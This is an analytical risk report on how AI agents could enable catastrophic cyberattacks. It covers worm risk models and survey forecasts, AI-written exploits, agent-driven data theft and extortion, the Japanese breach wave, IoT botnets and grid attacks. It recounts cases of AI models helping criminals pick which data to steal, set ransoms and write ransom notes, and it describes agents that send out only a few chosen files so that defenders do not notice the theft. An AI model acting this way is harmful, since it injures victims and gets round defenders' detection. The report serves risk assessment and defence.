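Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worst-case attack in 2017 would have caused about $100 billion in damage. This figure is their judgement rather than the output of any one method, but it is reasonable because the crude methods err in both directions and the most detailed one gives similar numbers. For an attack today, they use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion. Security has improved since 2017. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and modern defensive software can detect a machine that suddenly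 starts contacting thousands of others. A new worm would have to be more sophisticated than either of the earlier ones to do as much harm.

### The risk model

These figures say how much one attack might cost. To estimate the risk in a given year, Halstead and Righetti also need to know how likely an attack is. They divide attackers into five classes, matching the OC1 to OC5 levels described earlier, and estimate two probabilities for each. Capability is the chance that an attacker in the class could build a destructive worm within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one member of the class would release a worm if able to. Multiplying the two gives the chance of an attack from that class, p. The rest of the calculation is:

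Chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Expected damage = chance of at least one attack × damage per attack

The model covers only the first major attack in a year. A second might be less likely, because the first would frighten people into improving their security, or more likely, because it would inspire imitators.

A simplified example with two classes and invented numbers shows how the factors interact. Suppose lone professionals have a 1% chance of being capable and a 90% chance of being willing, states have a 90% chance of being capable and a 4% chance of being willing, and an attack costs $20 billion.

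| Change to the starting assumptions | Chance of an attack in a year | Expected damage in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | $0.9 billion |
| Lone professionals' willingness rises from 90% to 100% | 4.6% | $0.9 billion |
| States' willingness rises from 4% to 8% | 8.0% | $1.6 billion |
| Lone professionals' capability rises from 1% to 25% | 25.3% | $5.1 billion |
| Capability rises to 25%, but better defences halve the damage per attack | 25.3% | $2.5 billion |

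The largest increase comes from giving the ability to people who are already willing to use it. Making them more willing has almost no effect while they lack that ability. States, by contrast, already have the ability, so what matters is whether they want to use it.

### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti, in partnership with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed experts on cybersecurity and AI, as well as "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The first round, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents (13 superforecasters and 8 experts). The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17, of whom only 4 were experts. Respondents received a 16-page summary of the research with Halstead and Righetti's own probabilities removed, and earned an average of about $700.

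This survey is very small. The experts were people the researchers could easily reach, and some had also commented on drafts of the research. Respondents never discussed their answers together. Most of the questions were about hypothetical situations, so nobody will be able to check those answers against real outcomes.

The second round produced these median estimates, alongside the authors' own. Each cell gives the authors, then the experts, then the superforecasters:

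| Attacker | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest of the work | At least one is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, hobbyist | 0% / 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% / 1% | 99% / 90% / 99% |
| OC2, lone professional | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% | 8% / 0% / 7% | 85% / 85% / 99% |
| OC3, team of ten | 6% / 1% / 25% | 33% / 5% / 50% | 4% / 60% / 90% |
| OC4, state team of 100 | 33% / 27% / 70% | 100% / 55% / 95% | 4% / 57% / 18% |
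| OC5, state team of 1,000 | 95% / 94% / 95% | 100% / 98% / 99% | 3% / 35% / 5% |

The authors, superforecasters and experts agree that the most willing attackers are the least capable, but they disagree widely about how willing criminal groups and states are. Multiplying each group's median estimates gives a rough yearly chance of an attack of about 4% for the authors, 26% for the superforecasters and 38% for the experts. The historical rate is about 13% a year, based on two attacks between 2009 and 2025. The experts' figure is hard to reconcile with the absence of attacks in the eight years from 2018 to 2025, which would have had about a 2% chance of happening if the yearly chance of an attack were 38%.

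The survey then asked about a scenario called Elite Exploit Uplift, in which a study finds that AI enables a quarter of lone professionals to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. By default, anyone can download the AI model, and it has no safeguards. The risk model implies that expected damage from the first attack would then rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Respondents supplied the probabilities, but the cost per attack came from the authors.

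The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41% in this scenario, 3.5 times as high as without it. The median superforecaster put the chance at 15%, three times as high as without the scenario. The scenario also raised estimates of the total damage from all such worms in a year, from $15 billion to $67 billion among experts and from $10 billion to $33 billion among superforecasters.

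The relative increases are more believable than the totals. Even the totals without AI uplift are about ten times what the historical record implies, and Halstead and Righetti themselves find them implausible. Part of the excess comes from very unlikely disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance to losses of between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected yearly damage, but nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance.

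The risk model's increase of $1 billion to $10 billion also assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI. They can use the same AI models to find and patch flaws, but this probably helps them less in the first few months, while people are still installing the patches, than later.

### Why the capability forecasts look late

The median superforecaster expected Elite Exploit Uplift in 2029 and the median expert in 2031, according to the research summary, though a later passage gives 2030 and 2032. Both groups made these forecasts in the first round of the survey, before models' ability to exploit flaws jumped.

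In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to exploit a set of flaws in the Firefox browser and succeeded twice. Claude Mythos produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. None of the Mythos exploits that Anthropic described met every condition for an elite exploit. The closest one needed no action by the victim and gave complete control of the machine, but it worked on an operating system with far too few users to qualify.

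Models have improved again since then, as the Zero Energy results show. For the scenario to happen, the ability must also be widely available, and the NCSC expects downloadable models to match the Zero Energy results during 2027. Breaking into one test network is different from writing an exploit that works on ten million machines, so 2027 isn't certain, but it now looks more likely than 2029 and much more likely than 2031.

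### Are elite exploits really the bottleneck?

The survey's results matter most if a shortage of elite exploits is the main thing preventing another NotPetya, and there is good evidence that it is. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits it had stolen from the US National Security Agency. WannaCry and NotPetya, which both used these exploits, appeared within three months. No comparable worm has appeared at any other time since 2008. Elite exploits are also expensive, and their price would fall sharply if lone hackers could produce them. Halstead and Righetti estimate that one costs $100,000 to $1 million to develop, and brokers pay $1 million to $7 million.

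However, WannaCry and NotPetya both followed the same leak, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Two of the four data-destroying worms in Johansmeyer's dataset, ILOVEYOU and SirCam, used no elite exploit. ILOVEYOU infected about 50 million computers in 2000 by getting people to open an email attachment. Spam filters have since made such attacks much harder, but ILOVEYOU shows that a worm can spread widely without an elite exploit when other defences are weak. NotPetya could also infect computers that had installed the patch.

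The leak also made the exploits available to everyone for free. Hundreds of thousands of hobbyists and professionals could have used them, and at least a few surely wanted to. Yet only two governments produced a destructive worm on that scale before most people had installed the patch, and North Korea's was full of mistakes. So the rest of the work of building such a worm must also have been hard.

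The estimate depends heavily on how hard the rest of the worm is to build once an attacker has an exploit. A lone professional who already has an elite exploit is estimated to have only an 8% chance of completing the worm. If AI helped only with exploits, the chance of an attack by a lone professional would be 25% × 8% × 85%, or about 1.7% a year, which is too small to add much to the total. This case is unlikely, because an AI model that can write elite exploits would almost certainly be good at the other programming too. But the survey's large increases depend on AI helping with more than the exploit.

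The model also has a structural weakness that could instead make its answer too low. It treats everybody in a class as equally able, so an 8% chance means an 8% chance that all lone professionals can build the worm and a 92% chance that none can. But some are much better than others. If there are 10,000 of them, a quarter have elite exploits and 8% of that quarter can do the rest, then 200 people could build the worm. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying in a given year (an invented number), the chance of at least one attempt would be 18%, about ten times as high as the model's answer. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that it might have been better to include the number of attackers separately.

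### Agents that adapt

Halstead and Righetti exclude worms that can change their own code after release. They also note that an attacker might combine several weaker exploits instead of using an elite one. An autonomous agent could do both, and it could look for a different weakness in each organisation. It would therefore not need a single flaw shared by ten million machines, and one patch would not stop it.

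The price of this flexibility is speed and money. WannaCry doubled every 1.2 hours and cost North Korea almost nothing per victim. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to take over one small network in the Zero Energy test. Lloyd's mildest scenario, with $85 billion of damage across 250,000 companies, implies an average loss of $340,000 per company. Putting these together gives a rough idea of what different attackers could do:

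| Attacker's budget | Companies reached if every attempt works | Damage if every attempt works | Damage if 5% of attempts work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 (OC2) | 60 | $20 million | $1 million |
| $1 million (OC3) | 6,000 | $2 billion | $100 million |
| $10 million (OC4) | 60,000 | $20 billion | $1 billion |

The last column is more realistic for now, since Vapor Panda's success rate was below 5%. The table also leaves out defenders' reactions, which would matter a lot in a campaign that takes days. But the cost of a successful Zero Energy run fell by more than half between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and an agent that ran on its victims' computers, as an AI-driven worm might, would have almost no computing costs.

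The estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion a year is probably too low because it leaves out the risk added by adaptive agents, though any figure for the shortfall would be falsely precise. At today's prices, the added risk comes mainly from criminal groups and states, because a lone hacker can't afford enough attempts to do damage on the scale of WannaCry.

Agents could also make capable attackers more willing to launch destructive attacks. States and criminal groups have avoided destructive worms partly because they cannot control where the worms spread, as Russia found with NotPetya. The Ukrainian gang behind Conficker, a worm that infected about 10 million computers in 2008, never used it for a major attack because it had attracted too much attention. An agent that could recognise whose network it was in and spare unintended victims would remove much of that deterrent. It would probably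 do less damage per attack than a worm that hits everyone, but in the invented example above, raising the states' willingness from 4% to 8% nearly doubled the expected damage.

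## What harm follows when an agent steals data on a large scale?

Data theft is the harm AI agents have caused most often so far. In the espionage case Anthropic reported in 2025 and in the Hugging Face incident, the agents took data and broke nothing. Agents will probably make large thefts much more common, but a single theft is unlikely to be catastrophic unless it enables a different attack.

### How theft differs from disruption

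A company may not learn that someone has copied its files until it receives a demand for money months later, because the originals are still in place. It would know within minutes if a wiper had erased its computers. Backups limit the damage from a wiper, but they cannot make stolen data secret again. In 2024 a thief took records of the calls and texts of nearly all the mobile customers of AT&T, the American phone company. Wired reported that AT&T paid about $370,000 to have the records deleted. AT&T could not be sure that no copies were left.

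The harm also comes later than the theft, and often to somebody else. This makes the cost of theft much harder to estimate than that of an attack like NotPetya, where the date and the companies that stopped work are known. The owner of a stolen design might lose a contract to a rival five years later, and may never find out that the theft helped the rival win.

### What victims lose

People whose data is stolen face extortion and fraud. In 2018 and 2019 an intruder copied the records of about 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company. The extortion began only in the autumn of 2020, with a demand that the company pay about €450,000 in bitcoin. The extortionist published some patients' therapy notes and then emailed patients to demand €200 each. Vastaamo went bankrupt. A Finnish court convicted a man in 2024 of more than 20,000 attempted extortions and 20 completed ones,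 and he appealed. Only about one patient in a thousand paid, so the payments are a very poor measure of the harm to people whose therapy notes a stranger had read.

Companies can lose trade secrets. The best-documented American case involved an insider rather than hacking. In 2011 the Chinese wind turbine maker Sinovel recruited an employee of its American supplier, AMSC, to copy the source code that controlled its turbines, and then stopped buying from AMSC. According to the US Department of Justice, AMSC lost more than $1 billion in market value and almost 700 jobs. The judge put the loss from the theft at more than $550 million. The loss was so large because Sinovel was AMSC's largest customer and could use the code at once. Most stolen designs are worth far less because few thieves can manufacture the product.

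Governments can lose state secrets. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* recounts the 2015 theft from the US Office of Personnel Management, in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks copying security-clearance files. The government later counted 21.5 million people in the files, including applicants' spouses, and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. Applicants for a clearance have to disclose their debts, drug use and foreign contacts, so the files could show who might be open to blackmail or bribery. The Washington Post reported that the CIA pulled officers out of the Beijing embassy as a precaution. Stolen fingerprints could still identify a spy who has moved to a new posting.

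In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update to network-management software from the American company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The White House later said the Russians had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The Russians went unnoticed for roughly nine months, until the security company FireEye investigated a breach of its own network.

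Stolen passwords and other credentials cause harm because thieves can use them to get into other systems. The AT&T records were stolen in a 2024 campaign against customers of Snowflake, a cloud data company, in which about 165 organisations may have lost data. The security firm Mandiant found that the thieves had logged in with stolen passwords. Some of the passwords had been stolen in 2020 and still worked. Criminals also used stolen credentials to get into Change Healthcare, an American medical payments company, in 2024.

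### The cost of reading what was taken

Until recently, a spy agency or gang needed skilled people to keep its access to a network and more people to read the data it stole. Just Security cites work by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, showing that Russian hackers in Ukraine had used up their prepared resources within weeks of the 2022 invasion and fallen back on cruder methods.

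Criminals also need time to work out which of a company's stolen files would embarrass it most. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that ransomware became popular partly because it is generic, so a gang can lock files without understanding them. An agent could read the documents, images and recordings on each compromised system and tailor its demands to the victim. The paper argues for this effect without measuring it, but a rough calculation suggests that it could be large.

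Let c be the cost of one attempt, p the chance that it succeeds, r the cost of reading what was taken, and V the money the attacker expects to make from a successful theft. The attacker pays for every attempt but reads only after a success, so a victim is worth attacking when:

V > c/p + r

Suppose that a human attacker spends $10,000 on each attempt, the budget of a lone professional on RAND's scale, and pays a reader $30 an hour to spend two minutes on each stolen document. For an agent, the median attempt in the Zero Energy test cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens, and a 750-word document is roughly 1,000 tokens. Suppose also that both attackers succeed 5% of the time and steal 100,000 documents with each success.

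| | Human attacker | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per successful break-in (c/p) | $200,000 | $3,360 |
| Cost of reading the documents (r) | $100,000 | $230 |
| Smallest theft worth attempting | $300,000 | About $3,600 |

The threshold falls by a factor of about 80. The real gap is smaller, since human thieves search for keywords instead of reading everything. But even if reading cost them nothing, their threshold would still be more than 50 times the agent's. The table also leaves out the work of collecting and laundering the money, which may become the new bottleneck. Still, an agent could make it profitable to steal from a dental practice or small law firm that was never worth a professional thief's time.

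Agents might also steal data in ways that are harder to detect. Just Security describes small AI models that an attacker leaves on a compromised system to sort files and send out only the most valuable. Defenders often discover a theft because an unusual amount of data is leaving the network, so a thief who takes a hundred well-chosen documents is harder to notice than one who takes everything. Google's threat researchers have already found early versions of AI-powered malicious software in use.

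A shortage of labour may partly explain why the Russians behind the SolarWinds operation followed up on fewer than 1% of the organisations that had installed their code. Many of the rest were surely of no interest, but an agency with unlimited analysts would probably have looked at more of them. The Russians also had a reason to hold back, because discovery by one victim could end the operation for all of them, as FireEye's discovery did. If each victim had an independent 1% chance of noticing, an operation against 109 victims would stay secret about a third of the time, and one against 1,000 would almost never do so. Agents reduce the labour needed to attack each extra victim, but not the risk that the victim will notice. That risk should restrain spies more than criminals, who need to stay hidden only until they have the data.

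### Thefts with AI in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, Anthropic described the clearest case of AI-assisted extortion. A criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. He threatened to publish the data but did not encrypt any of it. Claude helped to choose which data to copy, used victims' financial records to set the ransoms, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The case is good evidence that an AI model can read through stolen data for an extortionist, but it reveals little about how profitable this is because Anthropic did not say how many victims paid.

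In February 2026 Bloomberg, citing research by the security company Gambit, reported a larger theft. A hacker had used Claude to take about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies, including material connected to 195 million taxpayer records. Some of the agencies denied that anyone had broken in. In both cases a person directed the AI, which did work that would previously have required a team.

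### Japan's autumn of data breaches

Japan has the best public figures on what may be a wave of such thefts. Companies there must report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, published its first preliminary count of breaches through unauthorised access in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026):

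| Month (2026) | Reports | Reports per day | Reports affecting more than 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

Companies in Japan reported 2,094 incidents in six and a half months, compared with 1,256 in the entire previous fiscal year, according to *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate in October was about nine times that of the spring. The number of people whose data was exposed, added up across incidents, was about 260 million, twice Japan's population. That total counts many people more than once, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), but it leaves out financial and telecoms companies.

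The number of breach reports can exceed the number of attacks, because a company and the contractor that holds its data may both report the same breach. One attack on a popular service can therefore produce many reports. On 13 November, an attack on KARTE, a service run by the company Plaid, caused breaches at about 2,200 companies. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a private survey in which breaches at such contractors rose from fewer than ten a month until the summer to 52 in November, out of 237 cases.

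Timing may also explain some of the rise. Hiroaki Kuramochi, chief technology officer of the security company LAC, thought that the cluster of announcements in late September came largely from investigations that happened to finish together. He told Yoshikawa (2026), in *不正アクセスなぜ急増 原因はAIか、それとも…… 専門家の見解は*, that no public information showed that AI agents were involved in those cases. News of the first breaches may also have led other companies to check their systems and find old intrusions. But double reporting and late discovery would have to be very common to produce a ninefold increase, and the largest breaches increased too.

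More evidence of AI's role emerged after Kuramochi spoke on 6 October. Investigators found ARTEX, the attack tool in the FBI's warning, on servers targeting Japanese companies, and identified eight firms that had disclosed breaches, according to eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026). On 26 October Japan's National Cybersecurity Office said it was highly likely that the attackers were using AI to examine targets and break in. It said they searched databases especially for personal information and took it in a relatively short time, according to a summary in ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026) reported another operation that used 44 cooperating AI agents to automate everything from scouting to theft. It probed at least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan,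 though being probed does not mean they were breached. By mid-November a Japanese-led investigation had found about 1,000 servers that attackers had probably used for AI-driven attacks since October, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026).

The direct evidence therefore covers only eight firms, which is less than 1% of the number of reports in early October. AI is still the most likely explanation for much of the increase, because free attack tools spread at about the same time and investigators found them on servers used to target Japanese companies. Nobody has shown how much of the increase AI caused, and it could be a third or nine-tenths.

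The attacks don't seem to have needed much skill. Paganini (2026), in *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI*, concludes that AI helped the attackers work on a larger scale, but that old systems and weak security still mattered most. This roughly fits the calculation above, in which cheap attempts reach badly protected companies that nobody had bothered with before. *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks*, from News On Japan, adds that Japanese companies used to be difficult targets for foreigners who couldn't read Japanese. This is plausible but unproven. South Korea, whose language might have given similar protection, had more than twice as many breach reports by late November as in all of 2025, according to Yoo (2026) in *올해 개인정보 유출신고, 작년 건수 2배 넘어*. However, a worldwide rise in attacks would explain that increase equally well.

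### Does one more leak matter?

Criminals have been stealing personal data for decades, and most adults in rich countries have probably had their name, address and email address stolen several times. Stealing them again gains a criminal very little. On this view, the figure of 260 million greatly overstates the new harm, because someone whose data is in three leaked databases isn't three times as exposed.

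The objection that the data has already leaked is right about contact details but much weaker for other data. Kuramochi pointed to driving licence numbers and photographs of faces, which people can't easily change, and to recent hotel bookings and refunds. A scam message about a hotel room the recipient booked last week is far more convincing than one about a lottery. Combining these records with old lists of names and addresses makes both more useful to a fraudster, who could use them to pass identity checks. Therapy notes, trade secrets and working passwords mostly haven't leaked before, so the objection hardly applies to them.

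Agents also make the data criminals already hold more valuable, because they can read through it at low cost. Someone with an old collection of stolen emails, too large for people to read, could now have an agent search it for affairs, tax fraud or passwords. A new theft would then add less harm, but only because the earlier thefts had become more dangerous.

### Could a theft be catastrophic by itself?

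Theft of personal data almost certainly couldn't reach the highest thresholds. After the credit agency Equifax lost the data of 147 million Americans in 2017, it agreed to pay up to $700 million, or less than $5 a person. At that rate, a thief would need the data of 21 billion people to cause a loss of $100 billion. Settlements leave out much of the harm, but even if the true loss per person were twenty times higher, the thief would need records on about a billion people, and very few databases hold that many. California's threshold of $1 billion is much easier to reach, if a court would count such losses as damage to property.

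The theft of trade secrets could do far more financial damage. In 2017 a private American group, the IP Commission, estimated that it cost the United States between $180 billion and $540 billion a year. The group simply assumed a loss of 1% to 3% of GDP, so the estimate deserves little confidence. It also covers thousands of thefts, many of them by insiders, and some of what the victims lost went to competitors who could then sell cheaper goods. Agents could increase these losses considerably without any one theft standing out.

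The theft of state secrets can get people killed. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012, though investigators disagreed about whether a hacked communication system or a traitor had exposed them. The theft of military plans shortly before a war could lead to thousands of deaths. The government that used the plans would bear much of the responsibility for those deaths, but the theft would have made them possible.

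Data theft would most plausibly lead to catastrophe if the stolen data could be used as a weapon. The clearest example so far is the theft of the National Security Agency exploits later used in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. A leading AI model could be similarly valuable to a thief. The harm would depend on how far the model was ahead of those that anyone can download. With today's lead of a few months, the thief would have a serious but short-lived advantage.

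An intruder who breaks in to steal data may also decide to wipe the computers. If the Russians had used SolarWinds to do this to all 18,000 customers, the damage would have been about $6 billion, assuming each customer lost $340,000, the average loss per company in Lloyd's mildest scenario.

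## What could an agent do with millions of seized connected devices?

An agent that controlled millions of cameras, routers and television boxes could knock almost any unprotected website off the internet. It could also leave a large region without home internet for weeks by ruining the routers. It probably couldn't black out a country by switching hijacked appliances on and off, because power grids have protections that would limit the damage to partial power cuts. Grid batteries and cars are a more serious worry, since a few companies can control very large numbers of them remotely.

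### Why devices are easy to seize and slow to repair

Many devices ship with an easily guessed password that most owners never change. Manufacturers often stop issuing updates after a few years, although a router or camera may stay in use for ten. Owners rarely notice a hijacking, because the device keeps working as before.

Old flaws therefore remain useful to attackers for a very long time. Evooo1Bot, a botnet active since July 2026, uses flaws dating from 2007 to 2025, according to Fortinet's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026). IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026) reports that FlyLegit, a small botnet with about 2,015 active devices in mainland China in early September, still spreads through weak passwords and a router flaw from 2018. In 2025 Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than 10 million Android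 devices. Many of these carried malicious software when they were sold, so their buyers had no chance to prevent the infection.

Restarting a device removes some kinds of malicious software, but a device that keeps its weak password may be infected again within minutes. Maersk could rebuild its PCs quickly after NotPetya because it owned them and employed technicians. By contrast, nobody has a list of the people who bought a particular cheap camera, and the camera's maker may no longer exist.

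### Flooding services with traffic

In 2016, the Mirai botnet took over about 600,000 cameras, video recorders and routers within months. That October, attackers using Mirai flooded Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic, and many people in the United States and Europe could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other large sites for much of a day. A British hacker, Daniel Kaye, used his own version of Mirai to attack Lonestar, a Liberian phone company, after someone at a competitor paid him to. Lonestar lost customers and tens of millions of dollars in revenue.

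The floods have since grown much larger. *Defending the Internet* (Yoachimik, 2025) reports that Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from such attacks, blocked a record attack of 7.3 terabits per second (Tbps) in May 2025. By the end of that year the record was 31.4 Tbps, roughly equal to 1.25 million simultaneous 4K video streams. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare mitigates record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack in Q4 2025* links this surge in attacks to Aisuru-Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of Android television devices.

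Cloudflare stopped the campaign without major disruption, according to TechRadar's *The biggest DDoS attack ever has been detected*. The record attack used about 6% of the company's 500 Tbps network capacity. But Cloudflare (2026) says that 0.1 Tbps can knock most unprotected data centres offline, and that even an attack lasting seconds can disrupt services for hours or days.

In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted Aisuru, KimWolf and two other botnets, which had infected more than three million devices in total. The operators had rented access to other criminals, and the botnets had issued over 300,000 attack commands. Some victims reported losses of tens of thousands of dollars, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Those losses are small for botnets that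 KrebsOnSecurity (2026) described as "capable of knocking nearly any target offline."

The operation's effect is unclear. Cloudflare blocked 130 attacks above 1 Tbps in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. Cloudflare (2026) suggests that the March operation may explain the fall in the third quarter, but the number had risen sixfold in the quarter right after the operation. Traffic that Cloudflare classifies as Mirai still made up 46.5% of the volume it blocked at the network level in the third quarter, ten years after Mirai's creators published its code.

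A much larger flood is possible. The largest botnet in one security report grew from 1.33 million to 13.5 million devices, according to TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks* (2026). If all three million devices in the March case contributed to the 31.4 Tbps record, 13.5 million similar devices could produce about 140 Tbps, and possibly more if fewer devices set the record. A flood that overwhelmed Cloudflare would affect a large part of the internet, because the company protects more than 20% of the web. In November 2025, a mistake in Cloudflare's own software made many large sites unavailable for several hours. To have the same effect, an attacker would have to keep the flood going while network operators around the world blocked the traffic.

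### Hiding an attacker's location

Attackers can also pass their traffic through somebody else's router. The victim then sees a connection from an ordinary home, perhaps in the same city, and blocking it could block real customers. Evooo1Bot can turn devices into lasting relays for such traffic.

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the American government links to the Chinese state, relayed its traffic through hundreds of old office and home routers to hide its access to American infrastructure. The routers' owners lost almost nothing, but the group could later have used that access to do serious damage. The FBI removed the malicious software from many of the routers in late 2023.

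Relaying criminals' traffic through hijacked machines has probably caused larger financial losses than using them to flood websites. In 2024 the US Justice Department dismantled 911 S5, a service that sold access to relays at 19 million internet addresses, which made its customers look like ordinary citizens. The department traced 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims to those addresses, with confirmed losses of more than $5.9 billion. The relays were mainly Windows computers rather than IoT devices, and the criminals might have committed some of the fraud without them.

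### Disabling the devices themselves

The clearest case of an attacker deliberately disabling connected devices came on 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Attackers broke into the network that managed satellite modems for the American company Viasat and sent commands that erased essential data from the modems' memory. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their internet connection. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia.

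Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems over the following weeks. Many owners could not restore the erased modems at home, so sending new ones was quicker, even though the old ones were physically undamaged. In Germany, operators lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, although the turbines kept generating. A Ukrainian official at first described a huge loss of communications at the start of the war, but later said the army had relied mainly on other connections.

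A larger attack in October 2023 received much less attention. Within three days, it disabled about 600,000 routers belonging to customers of one American internet provider, widely reported to be Windstream. The provider had to replace them. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker or a motive.

If replacing a device costs $200, including labour, the Windstream case would have cost about $120 million, and destroying 13.5 million devices would cost $2.7 billion. That is above California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, but reaching $100 billion through replacement costs alone would take 500 million devices. The loss of service could easily cost more than the hardware, because manufacturers don't keep millions of spare routers in stock and some households would wait for weeks. Many could use their phones in the meantime, if the mobile network could carry the extra traffic.

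Criminals have little reason to break the devices, since a broken router earns them nothing. A government at war might well do so, as might someone who wanted to cause as much disruption as possible.

### Could hijacked appliances unbalance a power grid?

A grid has to match supply and demand almost exactly at every moment. If demand suddenly rises, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls. If the frequency falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. Grid operators plan for this by predicting demand, assuming that millions of households won't all do the same unusual thing at once.

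*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated an attacker who used large numbers of seized air conditioners, water heaters and other high-powered appliances to change the demand for electricity. In a small model of the western American grid, a large enough jump in demand made every generator disconnect. In a model of Poland's grid at its summer peak in 2008, a much smaller change overloaded some power lines, and their failure overloaded others. The cascade disabled 263 lines and cut off 86% of demand.

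The same small change caused no power cuts in a model of the Polish grid from 2004, perhaps because its lines had more spare capacity. The result depended heavily on the condition of the grid. An attacker could also force the operator to buy expensive reserve power without causing a blackout. In one simulation, this raised generation costs by about 20%.

Soltan and colleagues acknowledged that their public data might not match real grids and that they did not fully model the systems that contain a failure once it begins, so their cascades may represent the worst case. The hijacked appliances would also all have to be on the same grid. Mirai's 600,000 devices were scattered around the world, which does little to hinder flooding a website but would make it much harder to disturb one country's electricity.

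A year later, *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) repeated the analysis with those protections included. It used a detailed model of a large North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points, compared with nine in the small model of the western grid. The simulation included automatic load shedding, in which the grid cuts off selected blocks of customers, but not hospitals, to reduce demand to match supply. It also accounted for the reaction time of safety equipment.

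The small change that did so much damage in the Polish model triggered none of these protections. A change ten times as large, which would have required more than eight million air conditioners, made the grid cut off 5% of demand, and it then stabilised. In the most extreme case, the grid split into separate sections and cut off up to a quarter of demand, but it avoided a complete blackout, from which a grid can take several days to restart.

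The two studies disagree mainly about how well the grid is prepared before the attack. American operators must be able to keep the power on after losing any single large component, such as a power station or a major line. Huang and colleagues argue that the small change in the Polish model would barely affect a grid that met this rule, so the modelled grid probably didn't meet it. Soltan and colleagues could reply that real grids sometimes fail to meet it too. Huang and colleagues concede that past blackouts have happened because a misconfigured safety device failed when operators were relying on it. They also assumed that the hijacked appliances were spread evenly across the grid, and left a more concentrated attack for later research.

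The 2019 study is more convincing because it models how a grid responds in an emergency. But its conclusion is less reassuring than its title, because if a grid sheds a quarter of demand, millions of people lose power even without a system blackout. Both studies also predate much of the growth in electric cars and home batteries, which draw more power than most appliances. Hijacked appliances could plausibly cause local or partial power cuts, but a national blackout is unlikely unless other things go wrong on the same day.

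### The 2026 study of grid batteries

Large batteries help balance the grid by storing electricity when there is too much and releasing it when there is too little. Many take instructions over the internet from a cloud service. Öhrström, Oscarsson and colleagues (2025), in *From Balance to Breach*, simulated a simplified version of this arrangement and found that an attacker who interfered with it could make the batteries threaten the grid's stability.

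In September 2026 the security company Centrii used that study to support a much larger claim about what a coordinated attack on batteries would cost. Its *New Modeling Shows 92% Probability of a Major Attack* (2026) announced estimates for Texas, and Batteries International's *Latest analysis warns on BESS cyber security as ‘billion-dollar-blackouts’ loom* (2026) gave the matching figures for Britain. Centrii published the analysis itself and named no outside funder. It sells software for managing security risks at energy sites, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results.

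The loss estimates are easier to judge next to a separate one. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that it would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage, or about $143 per person per day. If that rate also applied to Centrii's scenarios, their losses would imply the following:

| | Texas | Britain |
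|---|---|---|
| People affected | 30 million | 67 million |
| Centrii's estimated loss | $12 billion to $65 billion | £2 billion to £10 billion ($2.7 billion to $13.5 billion) |
| Loss per person | $400 to $2,200 | $40 to $200 |
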